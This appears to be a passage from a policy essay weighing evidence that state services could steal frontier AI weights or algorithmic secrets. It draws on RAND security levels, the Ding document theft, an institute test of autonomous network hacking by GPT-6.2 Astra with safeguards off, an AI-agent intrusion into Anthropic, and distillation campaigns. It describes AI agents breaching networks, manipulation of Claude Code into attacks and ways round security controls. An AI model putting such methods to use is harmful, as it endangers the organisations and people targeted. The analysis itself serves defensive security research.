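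GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its test networks.

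Twelve successes in 12 independent runs are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent. That figure applies only to this network, and repeating the same test would provide no evidence about a different company.

The conditions of the test limit what follows for weight theft. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets most of them out:

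- The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking.
- Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no staff watching for intruders.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. They still had no passwords.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.
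- The models had no internet access.

Because of the last condition, the test did not involve getting a large file out past a data cap. The institute still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since it thinks the models can probably do more than the test required.

The setup error makes the test more relevant to the comparison between Ding and an intelligence service. A foothold inside the network is roughly what an employee has on his first day, though he would also have a password. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about *a*, the chance of obtaining access, but a good deal about what someone can do with it. An engineer who lacks hacking skills could in principle get them from a model, whereas until recently he would have needed a gang or an intelligence service. This moves *q*ₑ closer to *q*ₛ.

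The median cost is also well under the $1,000 that RAND allows for an amateur attempt. In 2024, RAND's experts gave amateurs the lowest score for finding and using unknown software flaws, and top-priority state operations the highest. An intelligence service can use the same models, but it already had the top score on many of the hacking routes, so it has much less room to improve than weaker attackers do.

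Real attackers do not yet seem to be working at the level of the test. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC said in November it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get.

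OpenAI's safeguards may account for some of the difference, since the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra limits help with higher-risk hacking. No company can enforce such limits on open-weight models once people have downloaded them. The AI Security Institute measured these models as six to ten months behind the frontier on hacking tasks in 2025, and found a shorter lag earlier in 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* puts the new lag at four months. If that lag held, anyone could download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra by about March 2027. However, the institute warned that its finding did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that closed models made from April 2026.

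AI therefore seems likely to narrow the gap between states and lesser attackers in hacking but leave most of it in place elsewhere. A model that can move through a network doesn't give a gang the power to tap a country's telephone lines, protect its members from prosecution or threaten an engineer's relatives abroad.

The narrowing gap between gangs and states supports the claim that a state could steal model weights, since a theft that a well-equipped gang could manage is also within reach of a state. But it also makes a state harder to identify as the thief. Investigators could once have taken a highly skilled break-in as a sign that a government was involved, an inference that gets weaker with each model that lets a small group do the same work.

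### What a service would gain from the weights

Premise 4 was that a state service wants the weights and the algorithmic secrets. A service would probably accept them if someone offered them. Whether it would use one of its better operations to steal the weights depends on what else it could get for the same effort.

Training costs give a rough idea of what a theft saves. Besides the $78 million for GPT-4, RAND cites a reported cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. If an OC4 operation costs its full $10 million, it breaks even with a 13 per cent chance of getting GPT-4, or a 5 per cent chance of getting Gemini Ultra. An OC5 operation at its full $1 billion would cost five times as much as training Gemini Ultra, so even certain success wouldn't justify it on these figures. The figures leave out the research that came before the final training run, and newer models need far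 more computing power. Theft may also be worth more than the training cost to a country that can't buy enough advanced chips at any price. Even so, a state would probably reserve its most expensive methods for a model that gives it something it can't buy or build.

A state intelligence service might steal weights to get a model without restrictions. OpenAI gives a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals only to approved security users, whom it monitors. A thief with the weights would face no monitoring and could train the refusals away. The institute's test, run with safeguards switched off, therefore fairly shows what a service could get from stolen weights but not from a subscription. For an agency that breaks into networks, this is a much stronger motive than saving on training costs.

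That advantage is worth more the further behind the service's other options are. If a free model can do the same job four months later, the theft gains the service four months, minus the time spent planning it and moving the file. If open models fail to match the latest advances in closed ones, the service gains more time. The incentive is therefore strongest right after a closed model pulls far ahead, and companies probably guard such a model more closely than any other.

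Other routes require fewer resources than stealing weights. A foreign company can imitate a leading model through distillation, and a government can openly recruit engineers with good salaries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that the theft or leakage of methods "could compress years of AI progress". An intelligence service can pursue those methods with an OC3 budget and a researcher who talks too freely, and save its rarer abilities for other operations.

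Whether a state prefers to steal weights or algorithmic secrets should depend on its own industry, since a stolen method is of little use without developers who can apply it. China, the state that proponents of the argument usually have in mind, has such developers, and they already release models that come close to the frontier. By this reasoning, China usually has more to gain from algorithmic secrets than from weights. That could change quickly if an American company built a model that Chinese developers could not match within a few months, particularly one that was very good at hacking.

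## Which protections each kind of theft would test

We can also test premise 2 by asking which security controls each kind of thief would have to get past. Google's failure to stop Ding would be strong evidence about how well it protects its weights if the controls were the same, but weak evidence if they were different, however badly Google did.

RAND's two reports list the controls a company would need at each security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built their list for algorithmic insights on top of the older one for weights, so a company can't reach ISL3 without also meeting WSL3. One reason is that stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Most of the controls on written methods would apply just as well to Ding's design documents.

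The table compares three kinds of theft. A control is *tested* if a thief would usually have to get past it, *partly tested* if he would have to do so only on some routes, and *untested* if he could normally ignore it. These ratings are judgements based on RAND's descriptions and the cases so far, and they apply to a company that has the control in place.

| Control | Lowest RAND level | Employee copying documents | State service seeking algorithmic secrets | State service seeking weights |
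|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss prevention | ISL3 | Tested | Partly tested | Untested |
| Clipboard and screen-capture limits | ISL3 | Tested | Partly tested | Untested |
| Behaviour monitoring | ISL3 | Tested | Partly tested | Partly tested |
| Badge and travel checks | ISL4 | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested |
| Exit procedures | ISL2 | Tested | Partly tested | Untested |
| Division of research into compartments | ISL2, formal from ISL3 | Partly tested | Tested | Untested |
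| Storage only on servers | WSL2 | Untested | Untested | Tested |
| Few and narrow access routes | WSL3 | Untested | Untested | Tested |
| Approval by two people | WSL3 | Untested | Partly tested | Tested |
| Encryption during use | WSL4 | Untested | Untested | Tested |
| Outbound data caps | WSL4, in hardware | Untested | Untested | Tested |
| Hardware and supplier checks | WSL2, stricter from WSL4 | Untested | Partly tested | Partly tested |

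No control is marked "tested" for both an employee copying documents and an intelligence service seeking weights. The two cases overlap in monitoring and in checks on people's movements.

### Ding's actions and RAND's third level

Ding began by opening documents he had permission to read. At ISL3, RAND expects a company to divide its research into formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people. Ding could still have read the papers he needed for his job, but compartments might have blocked his access to others. The U.S. Department of Justice described his work as including software that helped GPUs run efficiently, yet three of the seven categories of stolen secrets concern Google's own TPU chips. If he didn't need the TPU specifications, narrower compartments would have made the theft smaller.

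He then pasted text and screenshots into Notes. RAND's clipboard and screen-capture limits address this step most directly, because they restrict copying from sensitive material into applications that the company doesn't manage. They would have stopped Ding only if Google had treated Notes, which comes with every Mac, as unmanaged. At this level, RAND also recommends labelling sensitive files so that the operating system can block saving them to unapproved places. But the label can be lost when someone pastes a file's text elsewhere, as happened with the information that Google's WebProtect system looked for. RAND addresses this only at ISL4, where the operating system tracks copies and exports made from a sensitive file.

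Data loss prevention software is meant to stop uploads like Ding's. At ISL3, RAND expects it to block or quarantine suspicious transfers, but prosecutors described Google's system as monitoring and logging them. Stopping the upload may have been harder for Google because Ding used a personal account on Google's own cloud service, which another company could have blocked entirely.

Behaviour monitoring uses software to learn what each employee normally does and raise an alert when that changes. The best chance of catching Ding this way was on the first day, when he uploaded 129 files. He had uploaded nearly 600 by the end of July 2022, and the remaining 650 or so took another nine months, an average of fewer than three a day. Slow, regular uploads can become part of the pattern the software has learned as normal, so this kind of monitoring should work better against a thief who copies files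 quickly.

In December 2023, Ding was uploading files from China while an intern scanned his badge in California on three days. The closest ISL3 measure is a random spot check of employees' workspaces and devices, which would have found Ding absent from his desk on any of those days. RAND's stronger measures, at ISL4, include biometric readers at the doors of high-risk areas, advance approval for foreign travel, and a programme that compares building entries with travel records.

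Google already had a system of that last kind, and it didn't detect the mismatch. According to the indictment, Google also automatically limited the network access of employees travelling in China. Ding still uploaded files from there. Either the limits didn't cover those uploads or Google's systems didn't detect where he was.

ISL2 includes exit procedures. A company should promptly cancel a departing employee's access, recover his devices, and have him confirm that he has returned or deleted its data. Google did all of this in some form. Ding signed a false statement that he had deleted everything, and security staff collected his laptop and phone from his home on 4 January 2024. Neither step affected the copies in his personal account, and a signed statement can't stop an employee who is willing to lie from keeping files.

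New-hire screening, another ISL3 measure, would probably have found nothing, because Google hired Ding in 2019, more than a year before he started talking to the recruiter in China.

Google had some version of many of the controls on RAND's list. But RAND defines its levels by results, and a company at ISL3 can "likely thwart" an insider. One successful insider doesn't prove that Google fell short of ISL3, since "likely" leaves room for failures. Still, the theft went on for eleven months and came to light through a tip, which suggests that Google's protection of these documents was closer to ISL2.

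Ding's theft also left some of Google's ordinary defences untested. The company authenticated every device before it could join the corporate network and required two-factor authentication for work accounts. A hacker in another country would have had to get past both, but Ding had a company laptop and his own account.

### Secrets that leave without a file

If a foreign intelligence service persuaded an employee to copy papers on training methods, the employee would face the same controls as Ding did. If the employee explained the methods in conversation instead, data loss prevention and clipboard limits would not help. The company's main protection would then be having limited what each employee knew.

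For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the central principle for protecting insights. At ISL2, managers share sensitive research only with people who need it. ISL3 adds codewords, lists of authorised people and separate confidentiality agreements. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a spy who gets hired into one should not be able to read another's contents. RAND concedes that such a spy would still be hard to detect.

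Compartments limit how many secrets one person can give away, but not how much each is worth. If a company divided its methods into ten compartments of equal value, a spy in one compartment would get a tenth of the total. If most of the value lay in one idea as compact as the transformer's attention mechanism, a spy in the compartment with that idea would get most of the value.

ISL4 also includes measures against eavesdropping, such as soundproofed rooms, a ban on outside devices in secure areas, and sensors that look for covert radio signals. The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room shows why a company might need several of these. Soundproofing doesn't help against a microphone already inside the room. A search at the door might have found the device, and stricter access controls might have kept out the engineer, who prosecutors say had no authority to enter the room.

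Another ISL4 measure is to give different people slightly different versions of a training recipe, so that the company can trace a leaked copy to its source. This works only if the company sees the leaked copy, and a competitor that quietly trains a model with the stolen recipe may never reveal it.

### Controls on the weights

Ding had to be able to read his documents to use them, and anyone who can read a document can copy it. But a company can let researchers query a model, measure its performance or even train it further without letting them open the file that contains its weights. In RAND's view, most uses don't require flexible access to the full weights, and several of its controls rely on this.

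The first step is to store the weights only on servers, which RAND requires at WSL2 and above. This rules out theft from a laptop, as long as nobody has made another copy. A company also has to track copies across its network, because a thief can bypass every control around the main copy by taking a forgotten one from a poorly protected machine.

At WSL3, authorised staff work with the weights only through software that offers a few simple operations and makes copying difficult. RAND also wants companies to reduce the number of people with access. Attackers then have fewer employees to approach, and the security team has less code to check for flaws.

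WSL3 also introduces approval by two people. If an intelligence service has a one-in-five chance of recruiting any particular employee, its chance of recruiting both approvers is one in 25, assuming their decisions are independent. The rule gives less protection against a hacker who takes over the login system and approves his own request from two accounts.

Encryption normally protects a file in storage or crossing a network, but a computer has to decrypt the file to use it. *Confidential computing*, a WSL4 measure, keeps the decrypted data inside a protected part of the chip that even the machine's administrator can't read. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step for weight security. In mid-2024 they considered it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for everyday use.

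RAND's WSL4 also includes hardware limits on outgoing data. An administrator can lift a software limit but would have to tamper with the equipment to get past a hardware one. Neither kind would have hindered Ding, whose uploads averaged about 4 megabytes a day.

Hardware and supplier checks protect against equipment or software that arrives compromised. RAND expects a review of suppliers' security at WSL2 and an audit of the code built into hardware at WSL4. At WSL5, a company would develop hardware and software itself or buy them only from extremely reliable sources. An employee who copies documents doesn't need to tamper with a supplier's products, but a state may have the time and money to do so.

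RAND also recommends independent layers of security, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others. It asks for two layers at WSL3, four at WSL4 and eight at WSL5. If an attacker has the same chance *q* of beating each of *k* independent layers, his chance of beating them all is

*q*ᵏ

An attacker who beats each layer half the time would get through two layers in 25 per cent of attempts, four in 6 per cent and eight in 0.4 per cent. One who beats each layer nine times in ten would still get through eight layers 43 per cent of the time. Extra layers therefore help much less against the most capable intelligence services, the attackers WSL5 is meant to protect against.

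### Where the two kinds of protection meet

Under RAND's levels, a company with a low score for protecting documents could still protect its weights well. Every ISL includes the matching WSL, so a company at ISL2 must have at least WSL2, but it could also have WSL3 or WSL4. Even if Ding's theft proved that Google was at ISL2, Google could have protected its weights at a higher level.

How much we should learn about weight controls from Ding's document theft depends on how strongly the two kinds of protection are correlated. Suppose that, before hearing about Ding, we thought a company's weight controls were equally likely to be strong or weak, and that such a theft would succeed at 90 per cent of companies with weak weight controls and 70 per cent of those with strong ones. Hearing about the theft should then raise our probability that the company's weight controls are weak from 50 to 56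 per cent. If such a theft would instead succeed at only 20 per cent of companies with strong controls, the probability should rise to 82 per cent.

Nobody has measured these percentages, but the lack of overlap between the controls makes the small increase more plausible for a company that keeps its weights on separate, restricted servers. The increase would be closer to the large one for a company that stored its weights on the same systems as its documents.

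The protections for documents and for model weights share some parts, even when the two are kept on separate servers. The same department may vet every employee, and the same login system may control access to both the documents and the servers that hold the weights. The security staff who investigate a suspicious upload may also investigate an alert from those servers.

A shared part can undo much of the benefit of separate layers. Let *c* be the chance that an attacker defeats a shared system that lets him past every layer. His overall chance of success is then

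*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ᵏ

If *c* is 5 per cent and he beats each of eight layers half the time, the result is about 5.4 per cent. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared system, so adding more layers would hardly reduce it.

Ding's case provides evidence about some of these shared parts. It did little to test Google's login system, because he used his own account, or its vetting, because he seems to have made his plans after Google hired him. The evidence about monitoring and investigation is stronger. Google's systems did not detect that his badge records conflicted with his location, and an investigator closed the inquiry while more than a thousand files remained in his other account. If the same people and systems handled alerts about the weights, those mistakes would be a reason to worry about the weights too.

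### The attackers Anthropic excluded

In 2024, RAND observed that AI companies' voluntary safety policies did not yet include concrete security plans. Anthropic was more specific in its May 2025 standard, naming the attackers it meant to stop and those it excluded.

This standard covered somewhat less than WSL3. RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders with significant access, such as a senior member of the research team, while Anthropic excluded employees who could get access to the weights. Anthropic also excluded states that had singled it out as a target, so it was not claiming WSL4 or WSL5.

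A month earlier, Dean had estimated from outside the company that Anthropic was at WSL2. The two accounts are compatible because Anthropic introduced some of its new controls after his forecast. Neither is a test of how well the controls worked.

An engineer at Anthropic with a job like Ding's might know a lot about the data centres without having access to the weights. Anthropic would have classed him as a "basic insider" and claimed to protect the weights from him. A foreign intelligence service would look for someone more useful, and the most useful recruits were the employees the standard excluded. Anthropic's claim would cover neither the service nor such a recruit.

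Anthropic's exclusions are better evidence for the capability claim than Ding's theft, because they concern the weights and come from the company that guards them. They also fit RAND's 2024 judgement that standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. However, a company may still stop an attacker it has not promised to stop.

### The Cathedral intrusion

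In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. The case shows how outsiders can get into part of an AI company without coming near its weights, as far as anyone has reported.

Four former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office in Donald Trump's administration, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the agents got in through weaknesses in other companies' software, which Anthropic used for administration, sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and messages in the chat service Slack, some of them about Anthropic's advanced models.

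Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of its systems, including business contacts and basic user account records. It said they had not reached the weights, the source code or users' conversations with its AI model, Claude. It also said the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into its own software, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*. The 12-hour figure therefore leaves out some of the effort.

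The intrusion took place under a programme in which Anthropic rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. RAND includes such programmes in WSL2, so looking for flaws was a normal part of good security. But Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and of exaggerating the risk to national security. Cathedral replied that it had accessed only the minimum data, in line with good research practice.

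Both sides have an interest in how the public sees the case. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the American government and companies, so a dramatic result is good advertising. Yildirim also notes that one of Cathedral's founders was reportedly involved in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic has an obvious reason to play down the damage.

The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's report. He thought the researchers had found a serious problem, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the Post's story. He thought companies everywhere struggle with the risks of connecting outside applications to their systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His criticism bears on the supplier checks in the table, although nobody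 has published the names of the suppliers or the flaws.

Anthropic's monitoring did somewhat better. The company says it noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and shut off the access the same day. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic also disabled the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed repairs, and found no sign that anyone else had used the same weaknesses. Noticing only some of the activity implies that the monitoring missed the rest, and the public doesn't know how much it missed.

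The intrusion is weak evidence about Anthropic's weight controls, because neither side has said that the agents tried to get from the business systems to the weights. Separate servers and restricted access might have stopped such an attempt. The agents may also have stayed away because taking the weights would have gone far beyond what a paid search for flaws allows. A foreign intelligence service would not have held back for that reason, and could have used the staff records and messages to choose employees to bribe or impersonate.

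The evidence is stronger for algorithmic secrets. Researchers discuss their methods in messages and meetings, and Cathedral reached both kinds of record. It is not public whether any of those records explained a valuable method. Even when a company reports that its weights and source code are safe, an intruder may have learned its methods by reading such records.

OpenAI had a similar problem a few weeks earlier. Yildirim mentions an "ethical hack" that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts. Those accounts hold no weights, but they could include questions about unpublished work.

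### What levels 4 and 5 would cost

According to RAND, the main drawbacks of the upper levels are restrictions on how people work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI developers may already have the measures in ISL1 and ISL2. They think an ordinary company could reach ISL3, though its staff would start to notice the constraints. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how the organisation operates.

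At ISL4, people with access to the most sensitive methods would work on networks not connected to the internet, in buildings without Wi-Fi. They would leave their phones outside some areas, where security staff could search people on the way out. They would need approval for foreign travel and have to report relationships that might expose them to pressure. Some would have to take holidays at set times, so that a colleague covering their job could notice anything wrong.

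ISL5 would end remote work on protected methods and might require some staff to live on site. Only people with a government security clearance, or an equivalent check, could access certain insights. Researchers in the most sensitive compartments could not work in others at the same time, which would be awkward in a field where people often combine ideas from several areas. Suitable buildings could take years to construct and approve, and some measures might be impossible without government help.

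WSL5 has a different drawback. All weights except copies in production use would be on a completely isolated network, and engineers could not connect an outside device to it even to fix an urgent fault. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could reach this level yet. It recommended developing hardware that could run a model for customers while keeping the model's weights locked inside.

The experts disagreed about how much of this was worthwhile. Some thought WSL3 would be enough against every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impractical. Some considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate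 work.

The experts RAND later consulted about insights disagreed partly along professional lines. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most experts from intelligence agencies considered them essential for defending against a state. Supporters of strict measures generally accepted that these would substantially reduce productivity, and critics generally accepted the need for security. They differed on whether a particular company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

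Companies have a reason to protect their weights better than their documents, because strict controls on weights mostly affect the people and machines that handle one kind of file. Strict controls on methods affect conversations, laptops, travel and publications throughout the research staff, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect them to conflict more with productivity. A company that will tolerate only so much disruption can therefore secure its weights better than its methods, which makes premise 2 less likely to hold for weights. Its algorithmic secrets may well remain about as exposed as Ding's documents were.

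## What the lack of a public weight theft can show

Showing that a state service has stolen a frontier model's weights requires evidence of an actual theft, and no publicly known case up to 5 December 2026 provides it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found no confirmed theft of weights a year earlier.

Evidence that attackers could steal weights has since grown. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December that puts both companies at or just below RAND's third security level for weights. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But the company had conceded in its August risk report that no frontier developer, itself included, was secure enough against sophisticated insiders and states that exploit chains of unknown software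 flaws. This evidence concerns what an attacker could do and doesn't establish whether anyone has stolen weights.

### The nearest cases

NovelAI, a small subscription service for writing fiction with AI, launched an anime picture generator in October 2022. Within days an intruder broke into its code repositories, and copies of its software and models spread through file-sharing networks. So an outsider has stolen the weights of a commercial model at least once. But NovelAI had made its picture model by further training Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download. The stolen model was also only a few gigabytes in size, and nobody has publicly connected the intruder with a government. The safety report's finding of no confirmed theft makes sense only if it refers to more important models.

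Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models, was much closer to the frontier. Its largest version had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within a week someone had leaked them on the message board 4chan, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk. The leaker was presumably an approved researcher, or someone who got a copy from one. The leak did not test the security of Meta's servers, because Meta had already sent the weights to researchers.

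A model from the French company Mistral also leaked in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, and described it as a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked irreversibly, and LLaMA is probably one of them.

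Mistral had a more serious break-in in May 2026. A hacker group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of Mistral's source code and training data and threatened to publish them unless someone bought them, according to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral traced the breach to a contaminated software toolkit and said its core systems were unaffected. The thieves were outsiders, but they wanted money, and the reported theft did not include weights.

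The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI, which Toner mentioned to the Senate, involved no weights either. A hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI kept this from the public for more than a year, as the *AI Data Leak Timeline* notes, until the New York Times reported it in July 2024. According to the newspaper, executives told the staff in April 2023 but saw no need to announce it publicly, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Outsiders can't check that belief, but it is the only published account of who was responsible.

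People can also use a frontier model without having its weights. In the spring of 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The key worked for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors could query the model but did not take its weights.

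Anthropic says that in September 2025 it identified a Chinese state-supported group that had done something comparable by manipulating its coding tool, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 organisations, with a few successes. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) takes this account from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October, which also describes weights as high-value targets for state espionage. Zhou's list of the China-related disclosures in the prospectus includes no theft of weights.

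The public learned of the NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu leaks because somebody posted the weights online. TeamPCP also wanted attention, since it was looking for a buyer. A state service that stole weights would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret. Banerjee points out in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* that a thief would not profit from offering a stolen model to the public, so even the most obvious commercial use would bring risk for little reward.

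### Three explanations for the silence

The simplest explanation is that no state service has taken frontier weights. Services may have tried and failed, or preferred easier ways to get what they wanted, such as hiring engineers or querying the models.

A theft may also have happened without the company ever noticing. Anthropic needed a tip to find out about the contractors, and Google needed one to find Ding's main uploads. The CIA did not discover Schulte's theft until WikiLeaks published the files. These examples show that capable organisations miss security breaches, but not that an AI company has missed the theft of its weights, which should be easier to notice.

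A company may also have noticed a theft and kept it secret. OpenAI kept the forum intrusion secret, although that involved conversations rather than weights and OpenAI thought it minor. A company that lost its weights would have stronger reasons both to call the authorities and to avoid publicity. The authorities might also ask the company to stay silent while they investigated, or because disclosure could reveal how they had found the thief.

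Someone who believes in a hidden theft can therefore explain why the public hasn't heard of it. This makes the belief hard to refute but doesn't support it, because the public would also have heard nothing if no theft had happened.

### Why careless thieves reach court

Before a theft can lead to a criminal trial, somebody has to notice it, connect it with a person, and find that person somewhere the police can make an arrest. Prosecutors also have to be willing to present the evidence in public. A careful thief can interfere with each of these steps. He can avoid logged systems, leave the country before anyone looks for him, and avoid presenting at investor events.

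Ding did badly on nearly all of them. He pitched in public and then returned to California with the files still in his personal account. An intelligence officer who never leaves his own country is much harder to put on trial. Xu Yanjun was tried in an American court only because he travelled to Belgium.

Suppose careless and careful thieves were equally common, but the careless were ten times as likely to reach court. Ten out of every eleven defendants would then be careless, and court reports would give a very misleading picture of the typical thief. But the reports would look much the same if careful thieves hardly existed. Trial records are therefore a poor guide to the skill of uncaught thieves, and they can't show whether there were any.

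### How far silence should lower an estimate

The lack of a publicly known theft is still some evidence that none has happened, because some thefts would have become public by now. The more likely a theft was to stay hidden, the weaker this evidence is.

All the figures in the following example are invented. Someone starts with a 10 per cent probability that a state service has stolen the weights of a frontier model. Let *h* be the chance that such a theft would still be hidden today. If there was no theft, there is nothing to reveal, so silence is certain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

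P(theft | silence) = 0.1*h* / (0.1*h* + 0.9)

If *h* is 80 per cent, the result is 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8 per cent. If *h* is 20 per cent, it is 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2 per cent. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore draw different conclusions from the lack of a public theft because one trusts the companies' monitoring and openness more.

The hidden cases include both thefts that nobody detected and thefts that a company detected but did not disclose. If *u* is the chance that a theft goes undetected, and *v* the chance that a detected one stays secret, then

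*h* = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *v*

With *u* at 60 per cent and *v* at 50 per cent, *h* is 80 per cent. Both *u* and *v* should also depend on the age of the theft. A defector, a journalist or an investigation has had three years to expose a theft from 2023, but almost no time to expose one from last month. The lack of a public theft is therefore better evidence about old models than about the newest ones, which a thief would want most.

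By the same arithmetic, the Ding case should change our beliefs about document security far more than our beliefs about stolen weights. Suppose that, before the case, we saw a 50 per cent chance that Google's document controls had a serious gap. Suppose also that a theft like Ding's would come to light at 30 per cent of companies with such a gap and at 1 per cent of those without one. Hearing of the case should then raise our estimate of the chance of a gap to about 97 per cent.

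Ding's case would raise the 8 per cent estimate of a state theft of weights only slightly. He would have had the same reasons to copy files for his start-up whether or not the Chinese state already had a copy of Gemini. But a company careless enough to lose its weights may also be more likely to lose its documents, so his case could be slightly more probable if a state has the weights. If the probability of his case is 12 per cent given a state theft and 10 per cent otherwise, the estimate rises from about 8 to about 9 per cent.

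### Fast progress in China

Another possible sign of a hidden theft is the speed at which Chinese companies have caught up. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* treats DeepSeek's success as a sign of how fragile America's lead is, and uses it to argue for protecting unreleased models from theft. Rapid progress is evidence of stolen weights only if it would be surprising without them. DeepSeek's success could therefore raise the suspicion of theft, but there are at least three other explanations for such rapid progress.

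Much of what a developer needs is public. The papers that introduced the transformer and reinforcement learning from human feedback are freely available, and Meta and others have released whole models. Chinese developers also publish their work. DeepSeek, for example, released the weights of its R1 reasoning model and a paper on how it trained them.

Companies with thousands of skilled engineers could also plausibly discover the same methods independently, and a shortage of advanced chips gives them a strong reason to look for methods that need less computing power. It also helps to know that something can be done. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, but by then DeepSeek already knew from o1 that reasoning models were worth building.

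The best-documented alternative is distillation, which requires a model's answers but not its weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers allegedly evaded Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers by using resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

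Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to requests, and in some cases information from other firms. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which would provide training data for a reasoning model. Others asked Claude to grade answers, so that its grades could serve as the reward signal in another model's training.

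The volume of text was small compared with a weight file. If an exchange averaged 1,000 tokens of about four bytes each, which is only a guess, 16 million exchanges would come to 64 gigabytes, about 3 per cent of a 2-terabyte file. The text also went out as ordinary answers to apparent customers, so a cap on outbound data high enough for the company to do business would not have stopped it.

OpenAI and Google reported similar attacks that February. Google described one involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that added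 Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

The published evidence only partly supports this strong causal claim. Anthropic likewise wrote that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but it did not measure how much worse the Chinese models would have been without those capabilities. DeepSeek, whose success did the most to raise the question, accounts for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges Anthropic counted.

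SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the advisory links DeepSeek's R1 and V3 to the distillation of models including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. All three came out after the original versions of V3 and R1, so they could have contributed only to later updates. The list also includes several variants of the older GPT-4, which DeepSeek could have used earlier.

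The accusers also have interests. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, and it used its report to argue that Chinese progress does not show the limits have failed. SecureWorld sees the advisory as part of a wider policy campaign by the administration. These interests are a reason to be more careful with the conclusions that Anthropic and the agencies draw from the account logs, though they do not make the logs false.

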